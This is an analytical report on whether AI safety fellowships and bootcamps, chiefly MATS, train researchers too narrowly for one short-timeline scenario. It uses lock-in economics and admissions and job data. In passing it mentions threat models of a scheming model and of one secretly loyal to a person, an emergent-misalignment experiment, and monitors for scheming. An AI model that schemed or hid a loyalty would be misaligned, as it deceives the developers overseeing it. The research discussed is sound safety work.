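# Skill and career lock-in from training AI safety researchers for one scenario

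## What would it mean for AI safety careers to be locked in?

AI safety research is the technical study of how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, especially catastrophes caused by more capable future systems. The field is young and small. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that around 300 people were doing technical work on existential risks from AI (risks to humanity's survival or long-run prospects) in 2022. Many newcomers enter through short training programmes that teach them to run experiments on current language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. That training suits a world in which such models soon become powerful enough to transform society. If AI develops differently, these researchers may need other skills and may find it hard to leave the work they know, a situation economists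 call lock-in.

### Who trains safety researchers, and who employs them

Safety researchers work in universities, at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at independent non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which evaluates leading models. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the magazine Transformer, traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago. It says the work has since moved away from universities towards companies and non-profits, which have more money and move faster. Many non-profits depend on a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI among the gravest risks. One of those donors, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.

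Routes into these jobs include PhDs, bootcamps and fellowships. A PhD is the usual preparation for leading research; 80,000 Hours reports that the vast majority of research leads have one. A bootcamp is a short, intensive course that teaches skills rather than producing new research. A fellowship is a funded, mentored research placement, usually lasting about three months. One prominent fellowship, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS, 2026), says it aims to relieve a shortage of talent in alignment and security research. Its mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, among others, so people who may later hire the fellows do much of the teaching.

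### Empirical work and theory

Most technical safety work falls somewhere between empirical research and theory. Empirical research uses experiments on existing models to evaluate what they can do, study their internals and test ways of training them. Theory is mathematical and conceptual work on agents, learning and alignment that does not depend on experiments with current models.

A well-known experiment by Betley and colleagues, summarised in the follow-up study *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), illustrates the empirical side of safety research. The team took language models that already behaved well and fine-tuned them, which means training them a little further, on a narrow set of answers containing computer code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and troubling answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. The effect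 did not appear when the team used secure code or presented the insecure code as teaching material. A project like this requires programming, access to models and a good sense of which comparison to run next. In *Aligning Language Models*, the description of an earlier fellowship stream, MATS told applicants to expect to spend 95% of their time on coding and experiments.

Theory looks quite different. One problem is to estimate a neural network's average output, E[f(x)], over inputs x from a known distribution. The simplest case is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a fixed nonlinear function. The obvious method is to sample N random inputs and average the network's outputs, but the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times the computation. *Estimating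 the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) instead uses "mechanistic estimation", which works out the answer from the network's structure. Even for random weights, the paper leaves open whether such a method can keep up with sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the permitted error shrinks towards zero. Trained networks are harder still, because training puts structure into the weights, and an estimator would probably need the record of the training process to find it.

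Progress on a question like this takes proofs and time, and the answer does not depend on which language model is current. MATS asks its theory applicants for mathematical maturity and a willingness to work on problems where finding the right formalisation is part of the work, and it warns that results take longer than in empirical research. Theory jobs are also scarcer, and 80,000 Hours could name only a few employers of theoretical contributors outside universities, chiefly the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley.

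Empirical and theoretical safety research overlap. MATS lists one stream, which builds mathematical theories of effects such as the one Betley's team found, under both its empirical and theory tracks. But the tracks are based on different assumptions. MATS says empirical progress comes from hands-on work with real models, and describes the empirical track as its largest and the most common way into technical safety research. The theory track is based on the view that scaling up current experimental techniques will leave some of the hardest problems unsolved.

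### Timelines, threat models and scenarios

Which bet looks better depends partly on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will have transformative effects. These forecasts are best expressed as probability distributions, because a single date leaves out how likely other dates are. Someone might put a 25% chance on the years before 2031, 35% on the following fifteen years, and the remaining 40% on later or never.

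How soon people expect human-level AI affects what they are willing to spend time on. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that a person who expects human-level AI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to spending three years learning a branch of mathematics.

A threat model is an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, including which system would cause it, by what route, and under what conditions. In one, a model schemes, hiding its real aims from its developers until it can act on them. In another, someone has secretly trained a model to serve his own interests, and the model conceals its loyalty to him. Both concern language models and fall within MATS's empirical streams, but they need different defences. To defend against secret loyalties, a company needs,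 among other things, tight security around its own training process, which is a job for people who know about insider threats.

In the short-timeline scenario, transformative AI arrives within about five years and is built from today's kind of language model. But it could arrive that soon from a different kind of system, or be built from language models and arrive decades later. Even if the scenario is right about both the timing and the type of system, the main danger could differ from the one researchers prepared for.

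### What economists mean by lock-in

The standard account of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studies a market in which people choose between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Chance events can lock such a market into one technology, even if it is not the best, and ordinary taxes or subsidies will not easily dislodge it.

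Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example in which some adopters prefer technology A and others prefer B. A person's favourite is initially worth 10 to her and the alternative 8, and each technology's value rises by 1 for every ten people who have already chosen it. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of past adopters, someone who prefers B gets 10 + n_B/10 from B and 8 + n_A/10 from A, so she chooses A once n_A − n_B is greater than 20. From then on every newcomer chooses A and its lead keeps growing. Arthur proved that if the two kinds of adopter arrive in random order, the gap will eventually pass 20 in one direction or the other, as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains.

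In a second version everybody has the same payoffs, and the technology that is better in the long run still loses.

| People who have already chosen that technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person chooses A because it gives 10 and B gives 4. Everyone after that also chooses A, because it gives at least as much as before and B still gives 4. After 90 adoptions, a newcomer gets 19 from A but would have gotten 31 from B if the others had chosen B.

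*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), the working paper that preceded the article, models adopters who each choose once and never switch. Lock-in therefore means that newcomers keep making the same choice. AI safety careers may follow a similar pattern. The more people run experiments on language models, the more mentors, tools and job openings a newcomer will find in that area, whatever her own tastes. Evidence is needed to establish how far the parallel holds.

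Training alone can cause lock-in. In Puffert's retelling, the economic historian Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard became the standard largely because typing schools and manuals happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, and new typists learned QWERTY because offices had it. David counted hard-to-reverse investment in human skill among the causes of lock-in.

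Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the case and the general lesson. They cited studies that gave the rival Dvorak keyboard an advantage of 2 to 6 percent at most, too little to justify retraining. They also argued that inferior outcomes rarely last if people can foresee a better one and coordinate. For instance, the supplier of B could sell below cost until enough people had joined. Defenders of the theory reply that foresight is usually poor when a technology is new. AI safety has a few large donors who could act as the supplier does in this example and pay people to enter neglected work early, provided they can tell which work that is.

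### General and specific training

Arthur's model deals with newcomers. For people who are already trained, the distinction between general and specific training in *Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1964) is more useful. General training raises a worker's productivity in many firms besides the one that provides it. For example, a machinist trained in the army can use his skills in a steel or aircraft firm. Specific training raises productivity more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere. Becker's examples include astronauts and fighter pilots, whose skills have little civilian use. Most on-the-job training is a mixture of the two. Workers with a lot of specific training have less reason to quit, because they would lose part of the return on it.

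Becker measured how specific skills are to a firm, but this kind of lock-in depends on how specific they are to a scenario, and the two measures can give opposite answers. An experimenter who is good at fine-tuning and probing language models could probably move from Anthropic to Redwood Research and lose very little effectiveness. Her training is general in Becker's sense, but it may still be highly specific to a world in which language models are the systems that matter. This can be measured by the transfer fraction, which is the share of a specialist's effectiveness, from 0 to 1, that survives a move to the other scenario's work. An active job market among AI companies is little evidence of how large that fraction is.

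In Becker's model of a competitive market, trainees pay for general training by accepting lower wages, so they have good reason to consider what it will be worth to them later. A fellowship such as MATS instead gives its fellows a stipend, housing and a computing budget. This allows people to train who could not otherwise afford to, and it lets donors and mentors choose much of what they learn.

### When specialisation becomes lock-in

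Researchers are locked in when their past training makes leaving a line of work so hard that they stay after the reasons for it have weakened. Specialisation alone is not lock-in. Someone who has spent ten years evaluating language models is simply an expert for as long as such evaluations are worth doing. She becomes locked in only if conditions change and she cannot or does not move to other work.

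A hypothetical example shows what might keep a researcher in the same kind of work. Hanna has a mathematics degree and some interest in theory. In 2026 she joins an empirical fellowship because most of the available places are in empirical work. She builds monitors that watch language models for signs of scheming, continues on an extension grant, and then takes a job at a non-profit. Suppose that by 2032 the leading AI systems have a quite different design and her monitors do not work on them.

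Her skills are the most visible obstacle. Her programming and experimental judgement carry over, but her feel for how language models respond to fine-tuning does not, and she has not written a proof in six years.

Hanna's credentials and contacts also tie her to her specialty. All her papers concern one kind of monitor, and the people who would vouch for her also work on it. This matters because people in the field hire through personal contacts. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than "a random person from the internet". Hanna has that advantage in her own area, but she would lose it by moving to one where nobody knows her.

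Her beliefs about the threat may hold her longer than either. MATS expects empirical fellows to be able to explain why their line of work reduces the risk from advanced AI. Hanna learned to give that explanation well, and her friends and former housemates give the same one. When the evidence turns against it, she may still read the evidence as supporting her work. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who see this danger of bias and groupthink in the study of scheming. Changing her mind would cost Hanna no money. The definition therefore also has to cover people like her, who could move but see no reason to.

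Institutions also contribute to lock-in. Hanna's employer has grants, software and a reputation built around monitoring. She now mentors fellows and picks applicants who can help with her projects. The selection process favours these applicants before she sees their names, because MATS screens empirical applicants with standardised tests of research taste and technical skill, including a coding assessment of three to five hours.

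A training programme can be locked in even if its graduates are mobile, because it can teach only what its mentors know. Programmes can add subjects quickly (MATS opened two new tracks for autumn 2026, one of them in biosecurity), but finding people to teach a subject that few have studied takes longer. A whole field can change direction even if every established member stays put, as long as newcomers work on other topics, and in a fast-growing field newcomers soon outnumber them. But if nobody wants to be the first to move to a topic where they would have no colleagues, the field can stay on course even though each member could easily leave. Evidence that individual scientists find it hard to change topic therefore does not settle whether AI safety as a field is locked in.

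### The argument in five premises

People who worry about lock-in conclude that the field should train researchers for a wider range of futures than it does now. The conclusion rests on five premises:

1. Training is concentrated: most new safety researchers learn the same kind of work, experiments on current language models.
2. A shared scenario caused the concentration. Programmes and funders chose this work because they expected transformative AI soon, from systems like today's.
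3. The scenario may prove wrong, in its date, in the kind of system or in the main threat.
4. Redeployment, which means moving trained researchers to a different topic, method or role, is slow or costly.
5. Variety is worth more than it costs. Part of its worth is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

If researchers' concentration in one kind of work came from something other than the scenario, such as cheap experiments or plentiful jobs, it could do just as much damage, but new forecasts would do little to undo it. If researchers can retrain in a few months, the field can specialise freely and move when forecasts change. Whether training people for other scenarios is worth what it displaces is the hardest question to settle, because every theorist a programme trains as insurance takes the place of an experimenter who might have been more useful under the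 short-timeline scenario. The answer also depends on how much warning the field would get. Even slow retraining is good enough with ten years' notice, but with one year's notice only people who already have the skill are of any use.

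## What do AI safety fellowships and bootcamps train people to do?

The first premise is that most new safety researchers learn the same kind of work. MATS publishes enough about its admissions to quantify this. Other programmes publish a curriculum, a list of projects or a short impact report, so there is less evidence about them.

### Who gets into MATS

The figures come from MATS (2026), which analysed five cohorts in May to help plan its autumn intake. The analysis names no author, but someone working for MATS evidently wrote it, because it draws on application records and mentors' evaluations and makes recommendations for the next round of admissions in the first person. It also uses a new full name for the programme, Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

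The written summaries in the analysis do not always match the tables. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* says the share of applicants with doctorates has shrunk modestly, but the table shows it rising from 20% to 28% over four cohorts and then dropping to 8% in summer 2026, when the education levels add up to only 75% of applicants. The counts of offers are more trustworthy, because offers and waiting-list places add up to the number of people mentors ranked.

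MATS received 2,203 applications for summer 2026, according to its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. A language model removed the roughly one-tenth of applicants who clearly fell short. Language models then graded the rest against written criteria, and 804 advanced to apply to individual mentors or teams, which MATS calls streams. Mentors ranked 189 of them. MATS offered places to 126, or 5.7% of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

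| Track selected | Applicants | Share of all applicants | Offers | Share of all offers | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 76% | 107 | 85% | 40 |
| Theory | 687 | 31% | 36 | 29% | 39 |
| Policy and Strategy | 445 | 20% | 17 | 13% | 13 |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 17% | 20 | 16% | 5 |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 13% | 6 | 5% | 8 |
| All, counting each person once | 2,203 | | 126 | | 63 |

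Applicants could select several tracks, so the rows overlap and the offers by track add up to 186 for 126 people. Somebody who selected both Empirical and Theory and then joined a theory stream appears in both rows. The 107 Empirical offers therefore went to people willing to do empirical work, some of whom may be doing something else.

The totals limit how much the tracks could have overlapped. Only 19 people received an offer without having selected Empirical, so at least 17 of the 36 who had selected Theory had also selected Empirical. The four other tracks account for 79 selections, so at least 47 people had selected only Empirical. According to the table, at most 90 could have done so.

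Most of this concentration predates MATS's selection of fellows, since three quarters of applicants had selected Empirical. Applicants presumably apply where they expect to find places, so their selections don't purely reflect what they want to learn. But few fellows seem to end up far from what they asked for. According to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, 40 of the 108 people who accepted an offer joined their first-choice stream, and 66 joined one of their top three.

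The waiting list has a different make-up. People who had selected Theory were 31% of applicants but 62% of the waiting list (39 of 63). Mentors thought well enough of them to rank them, but they did not get places. The most likely reason is that theory streams had few places, but at least 16 of the 39 had also selected Empirical and may have narrowly missed a place there.

### How MATS scores applicants

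Each applicant to the empirical track gets a single score, weighted 0.50 for research skills, 0.35 for technical execution and 0.15 for soft skills. Within technical execution, machine-learning engineering (building, training and running models) counts for 0.50, software engineering for 0.30 and mathematics for 0.20. Machine-learning engineering therefore makes up 0.175 of the whole score (0.35 × 0.50), two and a half times as much as mathematics, which makes up 0.07 (0.35 × 0.20).

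MATS then adjusts the research-skills mark for relevance. Applicants keep the full mark if their experience directly matches the streams they want to join. MATS multiplies the mark by 0.85 if their experience is adjacent and by 0.60 if it is distant.

Suppose two applicants both get 8 out of 10 in every category. One has evaluated language models before, and her score is 8.0. The other is an ecologist whose research counts as distant. She gets 0.50 × 0.60 × 8 = 2.4 for research skills and 0.50 × 8 = 4.0 for everything else, a total of 6.4. The ecologist would need full marks in every category to match the first applicant's 8.0.

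So the formula makes it hard for an accomplished scientist from another field to enter the empirical track, though such people are among the most likely to bring skills that the field lacks. The penalty depends on the stream, and a virologist who wants to test whether models can help somebody make a pathogen may well count as directly experienced. Applicants can also get around the score by doing well on a standard coding test. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that MATS advanced 14 people this way and that mentors ranked five of them. This helps outsiders who are strong programmers, but not those whose strength is mathematics.

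Staff chose the weights by judgement. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* calculates the weights that would best have predicted mentors' choices among 480 empirical applicants, 65 of whom mentors had ranked.

| Component | Weight in the formula | Weight that best fits mentors' rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 0.500 | 0.571 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 0.175 | 0.000 |
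| Software engineering | 0.105 | 0.148 |
| Mathematics | 0.070 | 0.234 |
| Soft skills | 0.150 | 0.047 |

By these figures, mentors cared more than three times as much about mathematics as the formula implies, and they were no more likely to choose better machine-learning engineers than weaker ones. It would be wrong to conclude that engineering does not matter to them.

All 480 applicants had already passed a filter that favoured engineers, so mentors had few weak ones left to turn down. The fitted weights are also only slightly more accurate than the formula. If one picks a ranked and an unranked applicant at random, the ranked one scores higher 71% of the time under the fitted weights and 67% under the formula, and the margins of error overlap.

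The preference for mathematics came mostly from interpretability streams. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* divides the empirical streams into families. The largest are AI control and oversight (13 streams), which studies how to supervise models and limit the damage they could do if they worked against their developers; testing for dangerous capabilities (11); and interpretability (8), the study of what happens inside a model. Among applicants with otherwise equal marks, a mathematics mark one standard deviation higher roughly tripled the odds that an interpretability stream would rank someone, but made hardly any difference in the other two families. The empirical streams therefore favor more than one skill profile, and interpretability researchers may find it easier to move into theory than people who build evaluations.

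In the same exercise, no other values for the relevance multipliers predicted mentors' rankings noticeably better than the ones used. This means only that mentors share the preference for direct experience, and is not evidence that outsiders do worse research once they join.

MATS cannot reliably predict who will do well. It reports that across three cohorts, coding test results helped predict who was admitted but had almost no correlation with mentors' later evaluations. All the application data together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those evaluations, respectively. Only admitted applicants were evaluated, which weakens any correlation, but the figures are still not strong evidence that a narrower intake is better.

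Applicants also rank a set of AI risks, and MATS scores how closely their order matches a reference order. Mentors ranked 15.1% of the fifth of applicants who came closest to the reference order and 3.8% of the fifth who were furthest from it, according to MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*. Close agreement may just reflect wide reading about AI safety, and MATS tells applicants that they should already know the main accounts of AI risk. Whatever the cause, the people who get in agree with one another about the dangers more than the people who apply do. If the reference order is wrong, a smaller share of them will have doubted it from the start.

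### What MATS fellows work on

Counting streams is a second way to measure concentration, and it doesn't depend on which boxes applicants ticked. For winter 2027, MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 56 different streams across seven tracks, and 34 of them (61%) appear under Empirical. Eleven appear under Policy and Governance. Six appear under Theory, but four of those are also under Empirical, which leaves the Alignment Research Center's and Richard Ngo's as the only streams listed under Theory alone. Streams differ in size, and the Anthropic stream pools many mentors, so the share of fellows who do empirical work could be well above or below 61%.

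The empirical track is somewhat varied. MATS defines the track by its methods and wants fellows whose main tool is machine-learning engineering, but one stream uses statistical physics to build simplified models of how networks learn. Another tries to make language models better at questions that have no checkable answer. In a third, the AI Village, fellows study what leading AI agents do when they pursue real-world goals with little supervision.

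A fellow sees little of this variety, however, because she spends ten weeks on one project. One mentor, whose stream builds monitors for scheming, recommends that fellows give the project 100% of their working time because he thinks people learn most that way. He may be right, but a fellow who works this way also leaves with deep experience of one technique and very little of any other.

MATS has been widening its range, and in autumn 2026 it added one track for biosecurity and another for founding and field-building. The biosecurity streams bring biologists and biological threats into the programme, but much of the work is still experiments on AI models, and seven of the nine streams for winter 2027 also appear under Empirical. The founding and field-building track changes the mix of skills more, because it is for people who want to start or run organisations and only one of its six streams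 is also an empirical one.

The range of research at MATS depends on its mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take only 80, so it had to turn many mentors down. It chooses mentors based on experts' opinions of the various research directions, and it tries to consult people with differing views. Critics dispute the resulting direction.

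### Where the alumni go

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded organisations in the field. In an earlier announcement, MATS limited both figures to people who finished before 2025. It also counted more than 200 alumni at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, but did not specify what kind of work they do there.

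A survey of MATS alumni from the third quarter of 2025 offers limited evidence. It drew 123 replies from a programme that had trained about 450 people, and MATS warns that respondents were disproportionately the engaged and successful ones. The survey's figures on employers are too inconsistent to rely on, because the table puts at least 83% of each cohort's respondents at safety organisations while the text gives a range that starts at 50%.

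When asked what they gained from the programme, 32 alumni named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The last three, which are the assets that tied Hanna to her specialty, together got more than twice as many mentions as skills did.

An earlier, smaller group had worse job outcomes. In December 2024, among MATS fellows who had stayed on for an extension that year, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were taking PhDs, 6% worked at technical safety organisations and 17% had not found a job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. The percentages are consistent with a group of as few as 18 people, so they can't be used to predict outcomes for later alumni.

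The best evidence from outside MATS is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a dataset of 647 people from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS. Clay reviewed their profiles by hand and included only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. He also puts the share still working in AI safety at about 80%, but he calls the figure directional because he produced it quickly, partly with AI tools, and had no formal definition of working in AI safety. In reply to a reader's question, he estimated that about 30 of the fellows worked outside the safety teams at companies building the most advanced AI systems.

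Clay's data on repeat fellowships bear more directly on lock-in. Most people seem to use a second fellowship to go further in the same kind of work rather than to learn a different one. Of the 647 people, 139 had done at least one other fellowship, and they mostly moved between technical programmes or between governance programmes. On the technical side, Clay found 13 links between MATS and SPAR, a programme that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA, a bootcamp. On the governance side, GovAI had 13 links with ERA, nine with IAPS and seven with Talos. Links between the two sides were rarer, with six between MATS and ERA and four between MATS and Talos.

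### Bootcamps and company fellowships

Many technical researchers start at ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which runs for four to five weeks in London. In its autumn 2026 curriculum, an optional first week covers the basics of neural networks and PyTorch, a standard library for programming them. In the second week, participants build their own copy of GPT-2, an early language model, and learn to trace how such models arrive at their outputs. They spend the third week on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, the fourth on evaluating language models and agents built from them, and the last on a project.

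Roughly half of the taught material would still be useful if the leading AI systems became a new kind of neural network. The first week would be useful for any neural network, as would much of the third, which covers general methods before those for training language models. The second and fourth weeks depend far more on current language models. None of the material is training in theory, which is reasonable for a self-described machine-learning bootcamp, but it matters if most technical newcomers take courses like it.

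ARENA teaches the same curriculum to people from very different fields. Its May–June 2026 course received 571 applications, and 26 people completed it. ARENA reports that twelve of them had a doctorate or were working towards one, and that the cohort's expertise included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. On a ten-point scale, participants' ratings of their own ability rose from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluating language models. They guessed that learning the whole course alone would have taken them almost ten weeks. Although these are self-assessments rather than test results, they suggest that scientists from other fields can learn the basics of empirical AI safety work quickly. Nobody has run a comparable course to find out how quickly AI safety researchers could learn the basics of another field.

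The course also raised participants' confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them, from 7.4 to 8.7 out of ten in five weeks.

OAISI, which runs a two-week bootcamp in Oxford, planned a second, broader stream for generalists in summer 2026 but dropped it, though it may try again.

AI companies now run their own fellowships. More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows programme since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on empirical questions that fit the company's research priorities, choosing among projects that mentors propose. In one project, fellows had a language model that favoured owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model came to prefer owls too, even though the numbers had nothing to do with owls. This happened only when both had started out as the same model. Anthropic says that over 65%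 of fellows have published work from their fellowship and over 35% went on to join the company full-time.

That hiring rate makes the fellowship partly a long job trial, which gives fellows a strong reason to learn what Anthropic needs. The company doesn't require a PhD or earlier machine-learning experience. The fellowship's tracks for January 2027 are somewhat broader than before. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists safety, security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and a track in economics and policy.

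OpenAI's first Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027. The priorities that OpenAI (2026) announced include safety evaluation, robustness, ethics, the oversight of AI agents and severe forms of misuse. The company prefers technical, empirically grounded work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that fellows have to produce a paper, a benchmark or a dataset by the end. Fellows can build a benchmark in five months, but that is rarely enough time to learn a new branch of mathematics and prove something with it.

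### Programmes that train for other work

The clearest exception among research fellowships is PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), apparently now called Principles of Intelligence. It is aimed at people with PhDs and other experienced researchers, and it draws on the sciences of natural and social systems for ideas about AI. An ecologist would lose two fifths of her research-skills mark at MATS if her work counted as distant from the streams she chose, but her background would suit her to PIBBSS. The programme is small, though. Clay found 31 of its alumni, compared with 218 from MATS.

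Governance is a much larger exception. GovAI, Talos and IAPS, which all work on AI policy, and Tarbell, which trains journalists, account for 213 of the 647 people in Clay's dataset, or about a third. A commenter on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* noted that two thirds of ERA's places were going to governance and technical governance projects, and cited this as proof that MATS's technical emphasis was a choice. Clay picked his nine programmes somewhat arbitrarily and left out SPAR and the company fellowships, so a third is not a reliable estimate for the whole field, but it is enough to show that fellowships as a whole are more varied than MATS. The evidence for concentration is stronger within technical research, where experiments on current models clearly dominate.

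AI safety programmes mostly train people to do research. An April 2026 estimate was that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, while about seven programmes for other kinds of work, such as journalism, policy placements and starting organisations, would train around 300. The estimate came from people who were launching a programme for generalists and stood to benefit from showing a large gap. But the ratio is about seven to one, so research trainees would outnumber the others even if the figures were quite wrong.

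The larger figure is partly an extrapolation from data that end in late 2024. It counts places, so anyone who does two fellowships in a year is counted twice. It also includes governance fellowships and a few that specialise in theory, so not everyone it counts is learning to run experiments. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, and at about 120 fellows each it would supply 14% to 18% of the total. Almost all the detailed evidence about what programmes select for comes from MATS.

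These figures also don't show how skills are distributed across the field. MATS counts people by track, Clay by fellowship, and the April estimate by type of programme. None of them shows how many working researchers can prove a theorem, run a large experiment or negotiate with a regulator, and all of them leave out people who entered through a PhD or an ordinary job at an AI company. Clay lists the share of alumni who remain in AI safety after one, two and three years as an open question. Detecting lock-in would also require knowing whether those who remain still do the kind of work their fellowship taught them.

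## Why did training move toward experiments on current language models?

Theory used to make up more of AI safety training. By one commenter's count, an early MATS cohort had six mentors who studied the basic principles of agency, meaning what it takes for any system to pursue goals. A later, larger programme listed five mentors under agency, but only two of them studied those principles. The other three worked on today's AI agents or on AI consciousness and welfare. Ryan Kidd, one of the heads of MATS, confirmed in the discussion under his *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the programme had increasingly moved from theoretical to empirical mentors and research agendas.

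The short-timeline scenario is one possible cause, because it leaves little time for slow theoretical work. But the shift could also have more ordinary causes. Employers may have wanted experimenters, and language models became good enough to be worth experimenting on. Young researchers need work that a stranger can judge quickly. Money and computing power went to AI companies, whose safety teams study their employers' models.

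### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

Much of the evidence about employers comes from MATS itself. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), by yams (a username), Jones and colleagues, draws on 31 interviews of 30 minutes to two hours with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. The team promised anonymity and published what they took to be the consensus, so readers cannot tell how many people held each view.

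The team sorted researchers into three types. An Iterator is a strong experimenter who learns from each result and quickly starts the next experiment. A Connector is a conceptual thinker who links theory to experiment and chooses what to test using her own model of the problem. An Amplifier knows enough to be useful as a researcher but does the most good as a manager or communicator. Pure theorists are rare in this scheme because most Connectors also run experiments. The team believed there were few openings for theory that is not about today's kind of AI.

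| Where | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The reasons were mostly practical. Safety teams at AI companies had a backlog of experiments they wanted to run. Small organisations had usually grown out of one Connector's idea and needed people to carry it out more than they needed someone with a different idea. As they approached 20 staff, they also needed managers. Many interviewees asked for something like 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

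University researchers also wanted Iterators most, but they valued Connectors more than companies and small organisations did. They treated the transformer, the design behind current language models, as one of many kinds of AI worth studying. This is some evidence that the scenario was a cause of the shift, since the people least committed to language models were the keenest on Connectors. But universities reward original ideas whatever their staff expect of AI, which could also explain the preference.

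Iterators were also easier to train. Someone with proven technical ability can become useful fairly quickly with a problem to solve and a supportive community. A Connector needs long conversations with experts who have little time, and may produce few results along the way. The team favoured Iterators because they were comparatively easy to identify, train and place in jobs. None of these reasons depends on when transformative AI will arrive.

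The most direct evidence that MATS's choice did not rest on short timelines comes from one author's reply to a reader. The reader had suggested that extra experimenters would bring diminishing returns, but that training them might still be worthwhile if timelines were short. The author replied that the backlog was so large that the need for Iterators probably held "even in long timelines". The author meant the advice for the next few months at least, and wanted the field to keep adjusting the mix. This is one person's account, and it does not explain why employers had such a backlog.

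Another reader pointed out a weakness in the method. He thought asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need was a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An organisation with a research agenda has no vacancy for somebody with a rival one. The field may still need new agendas, but a survey can't include the organisations that would pursue them because they don't exist yet.

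### Later surveys and job advertisements

MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and Teichman describes his findings as a synthesis of impressions. Technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI systems take over more of the routine experimental work. In 2024, interviewees' predictions had shown no consistent pattern.

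By late 2025 organisations were short of senior researchers who could supervise others, so they hired only people who needed little supervision. They put the most trust in their own experience of working with a candidate, or in a recommendation from a colleague who had. Fellowships provide this evidence. A mentor who runs experiments can vouch for a good experimenter, but she hasn't been able to see whether the same fellow would make a good theorist.

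A survey by 80,000 Hours gives a different impression of what was scarce. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) summarises replies from 38 people who run organisations working on advanced AI. They had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI, but the summary does not list experimenters. This does not contradict the MATS interviews, because employers can want many experimenters and still find them easily. But it makes it less likely that an acute shortage of experimenters explains why programmes were still training so many of them in 2025. The summary is short and gives no counts.

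A member of the Astra Fellowship counted the skill labels that 80,000 Hours had attached to 3,654 AI safety and security vacancies on its job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Research was the most common, on 43% of vacancies, followed by policy (24%), software engineering (21%), operations (19%) and information security (19%). Some vacancies had two or three of these labels.

The research label covers theory, experiments and policy research. The number of experimental jobs can be roughly estimated by counting the research vacancies that also require software engineering.

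| Employer | All vacancies | Research vacancies | Research vacancies that also call for software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 229 | 196 | 23 (12%) |
| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | 205 | 43 (21%) |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 117 | 45 (38%) |
| AI companies | 645 | 239 | 111 (46%) |
| All employers | 3,654 | 1,571 | 362 (23%) |

By this measure, demand for researchers who can also engineer is strongest at AI companies and the AI Security Institute. This fits the view that training followed the companies. But the published counts pool all three years, so they cannot show whether demand for experimenters rose before or after training moved. The job board also misses posts that organisations fill privately, and more than half of the vacancies came from employers that the analysis did not categorise.

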